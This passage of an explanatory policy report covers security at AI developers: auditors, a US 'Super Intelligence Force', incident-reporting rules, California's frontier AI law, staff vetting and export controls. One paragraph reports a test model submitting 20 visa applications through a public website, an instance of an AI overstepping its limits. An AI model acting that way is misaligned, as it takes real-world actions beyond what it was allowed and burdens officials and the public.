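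An auditor could do some good even without legal powers. OpenAI missed several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and an outsider who talked to different teams might have connected them. But each company picks and pays its own auditor, and the accord has no equivalent of the board that oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created that board after the Enron scandal, and it can fine auditors or ban them from the work.

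On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, and has pointed to financial regulation as a model. But nothing the government had released by early October gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. One of the Force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then wrote the risk assessment against the company.

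At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force planned how to carry out the accord, asked the president's science advisers to study the risks, and set up committees, according to Frudd in The Epoch Times. It has 120 days to report to Trump. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's reported charter includes the question of whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get around safeguards.

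The Force has since told Axios that reporting and fixing incidents is a national-security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The statement came after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. Officials processed none of them. A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, and the article mentions no inspections or penalties.

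As of September, no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This rule has presumably applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November. The rule protects shareholders, so an incident worrying for the country but financially trivial might never become public.

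California has gone further. Since January 2026, it has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. Large developers that don't report risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

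The California law is binding, but it is a weak defence against espionage. Its definition of a reportable incident covers unauthorised access to model weights when this results in death or injury, so a spy who only copied a model might not trigger any duty to report. The law also applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 alone would not have passed that threshold.

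Congress could close these gaps but hasn't. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required a kill switch for AI systems that get out of control, according to Mint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law, such as compulsory audits and a regulator that could stop a dangerous release. Large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than start-ups, so Anthropic might also benefit commercially. That is a reason to limit compulsory audits to the few companies whose models are powerful enough to need them, rather than to reject audits altogether.

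### What does better security cost?

Rosen warned in the Financial Times that isolating systems and restricting access could slow research. A researcher who wants to try an idea on the newest model today may only need to log in. On an isolated system, she might have to go to a particular room, ask a colleague to approve the experiment and wait for somebody to check the software she brings, so she may try fewer ideas.

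UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly for security and partly because it wanted the model to behave more reliably. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of chips, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing other companies' software with its own. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

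Six weeks is a lot in this industry. The best closed models are only about four months, or 17 weeks, ahead of the best open ones. Suppose that a theft would cost a developer this whole lead, and that the six-week delay is entirely for security. The delay then breaks even if it reduces the chance of theft by:

6 ÷ 17 ≈ 35 percentage points

Few security teams could prove they had met such a demanding standard. But isolated clusters will also protect later models, and if the same work protects three models in a row, it has to reduce the risk for each by only about 12 points. The calculation also leaves out what a hostile government could do with the stolen model, which matters most to everyone outside the company.

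This omission is the best argument for Anne Neuberger's view that the government should require developers to do more. A developer pays for all of its own security, but if a spy steals its model and uses it to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear much of the loss, so the developer has too little reason to spend. A common requirement would also keep careful American companies from falling behind careless American ones. It wouldn't apply to Chinese competitors, but better security would make it harder for them to catch up by stealing.

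### Should developers vet foreign-born staff more closely?

Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic control of AI, argued in November that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. According to Mint, its chair, Amy Kremer, said a spy doesn't have to steal an entire model: "You can just find out what they're working on, who their partners are". The danger is real, since ideas can leak through conversation. Ding is a Chinese national, and the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room is a Saudi citizen. A government can also threaten an employee's parents if they still live in its territory, which is harder to do if the whole family lives in the United States.

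John C. Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC, argued against broad suspicion in testimony in June 2026. The United States had already tried something similar with the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The initiative was meant to fight economic espionage, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases involved a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then.

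The conviction rate was low partly because some cases were still open and some defendants were hackers in China who will never appear in an American court. The cases against academics are harder to defend. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a year after his arrest. Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, said when he ended the initiative that he had found no bias in its decisions, but that it had created a harmful perception that the department used a lower standard to prosecute people with ties to China.

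Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of those who responded, 72% didn't feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

AI developers would suffer more than most employers if such people left. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree doesn't establish nationality, and many of these researchers are now American citizens. But an American developer that hired only people with American first degrees would exclude almost two-thirds of these top researchers.

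Some of those it turned away would presumably take what they know to its Chinese competitors. This has happened before. In 1950 the US government accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its first ballistic missiles.

Screening by nationality is also a poor way to find spies, because spies are so rare that almost everyone flagged would be innocent. In the chip industry, the engineers who stole from Samsung were South Korean and those who stole from TSMC were Taiwanese, so a ban on foreigners would have excluded none of them. Similarly, a ban on Chinese citizens at OpenAI would not have affected a Saudi.

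It makes more sense to vet people according to what they can access. Anyone who can copy the weights of an unreleased model should undergo a thorough check, wherever they were born, covering debts, undisclosed jobs and contacts with foreign officials. Ding's secret position as a company's chief technology officer was a better warning sign than his passport. The government's offer to help with vetting would be useful because an employer can't search intelligence files. But its usual method would be too slow, given that the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic as a company. The clearance system also largely excludes people who aren't American citizens.

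### What would transfer from chips and biotechnology?

Biotechnology already has a system that vets people according to what they can access. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who wants to work with dangerous pathogens such as the Ebola virus, including American citizens, must pass an FBI check. The law excludes some groups, including most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. For AI developers, a version without the nationality rule would work well for protecting model weights, because fairly few people need direct access to them. It would work less well for training methods, which hundreds of researchers need to know to do their jobs.

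**Export controls** have been the main American tool for chips. They work on ASML's lithography machines because ASML is their only seller and each machine is the size of a bus. They are also expensive for the companies they restrict. When the US government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chips in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and orders it no longer needed.

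In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to AI with a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. A licence requirement could usefully make developers secure the copies they keep in foreign data centres. But thieves wouldn't apply for a licence, and customs officers couldn't stop them from sending the weights abroad over the internet.

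Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. A chip maker may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer can work on an advanced process. Applying this rule to AI training methods would affect a large share of the researchers who invent them, and officials would have to update the list of controlled methods every few months.

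Chip manufacturers also received **subsidies with conditions**. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to build and modernise factories in the United States, and companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. TSMC's award was up to $6.6 billion. Money would be a weak incentive for a leading AI developer such as Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares.

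The conditions could still apply to AI developers if the government attached them to something developers can't buy, such as classified warnings about spies. The NSA could offer its fullest help only to companies that reach an agreed level of security, let inspectors confirm it, and report every serious intrusion. Trump's memorandum requires nothing in return, so developers can take the help and leave their worst weaknesses unfixed. A developer that refused the deal would lose the help despite needing it most, so the government should keep giving urgent warnings to every developer.

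**Procurement bans**, such as those in the BIOSECURE Act, would be somewhat difficult to apply to Chinese AI developers. A federal agency can easily stop using DeepSeek's chatbot, but it is harder to tell whether a contractor has built a product on a downloaded Chinese model, because the contractor can rename the model and train it further. Contractors would have to declare which models they use, and agencies would have to punish false declarations.

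A ban on an American developer also hurts the government, which has only a few leading models to choose from. The exceptions in Trump's memorandum reflect this. The threat of a ban is also fairly weak. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about a quarter of 1% of what the company raised on the stock market. Security requirements in contracts are weak for the same reason, although they at least give a developer a way to keep the government as a customer. A government that wants to change how developers protect models sold mainly to businesses and the public will need a law that covers developers whether or not they work for the state.
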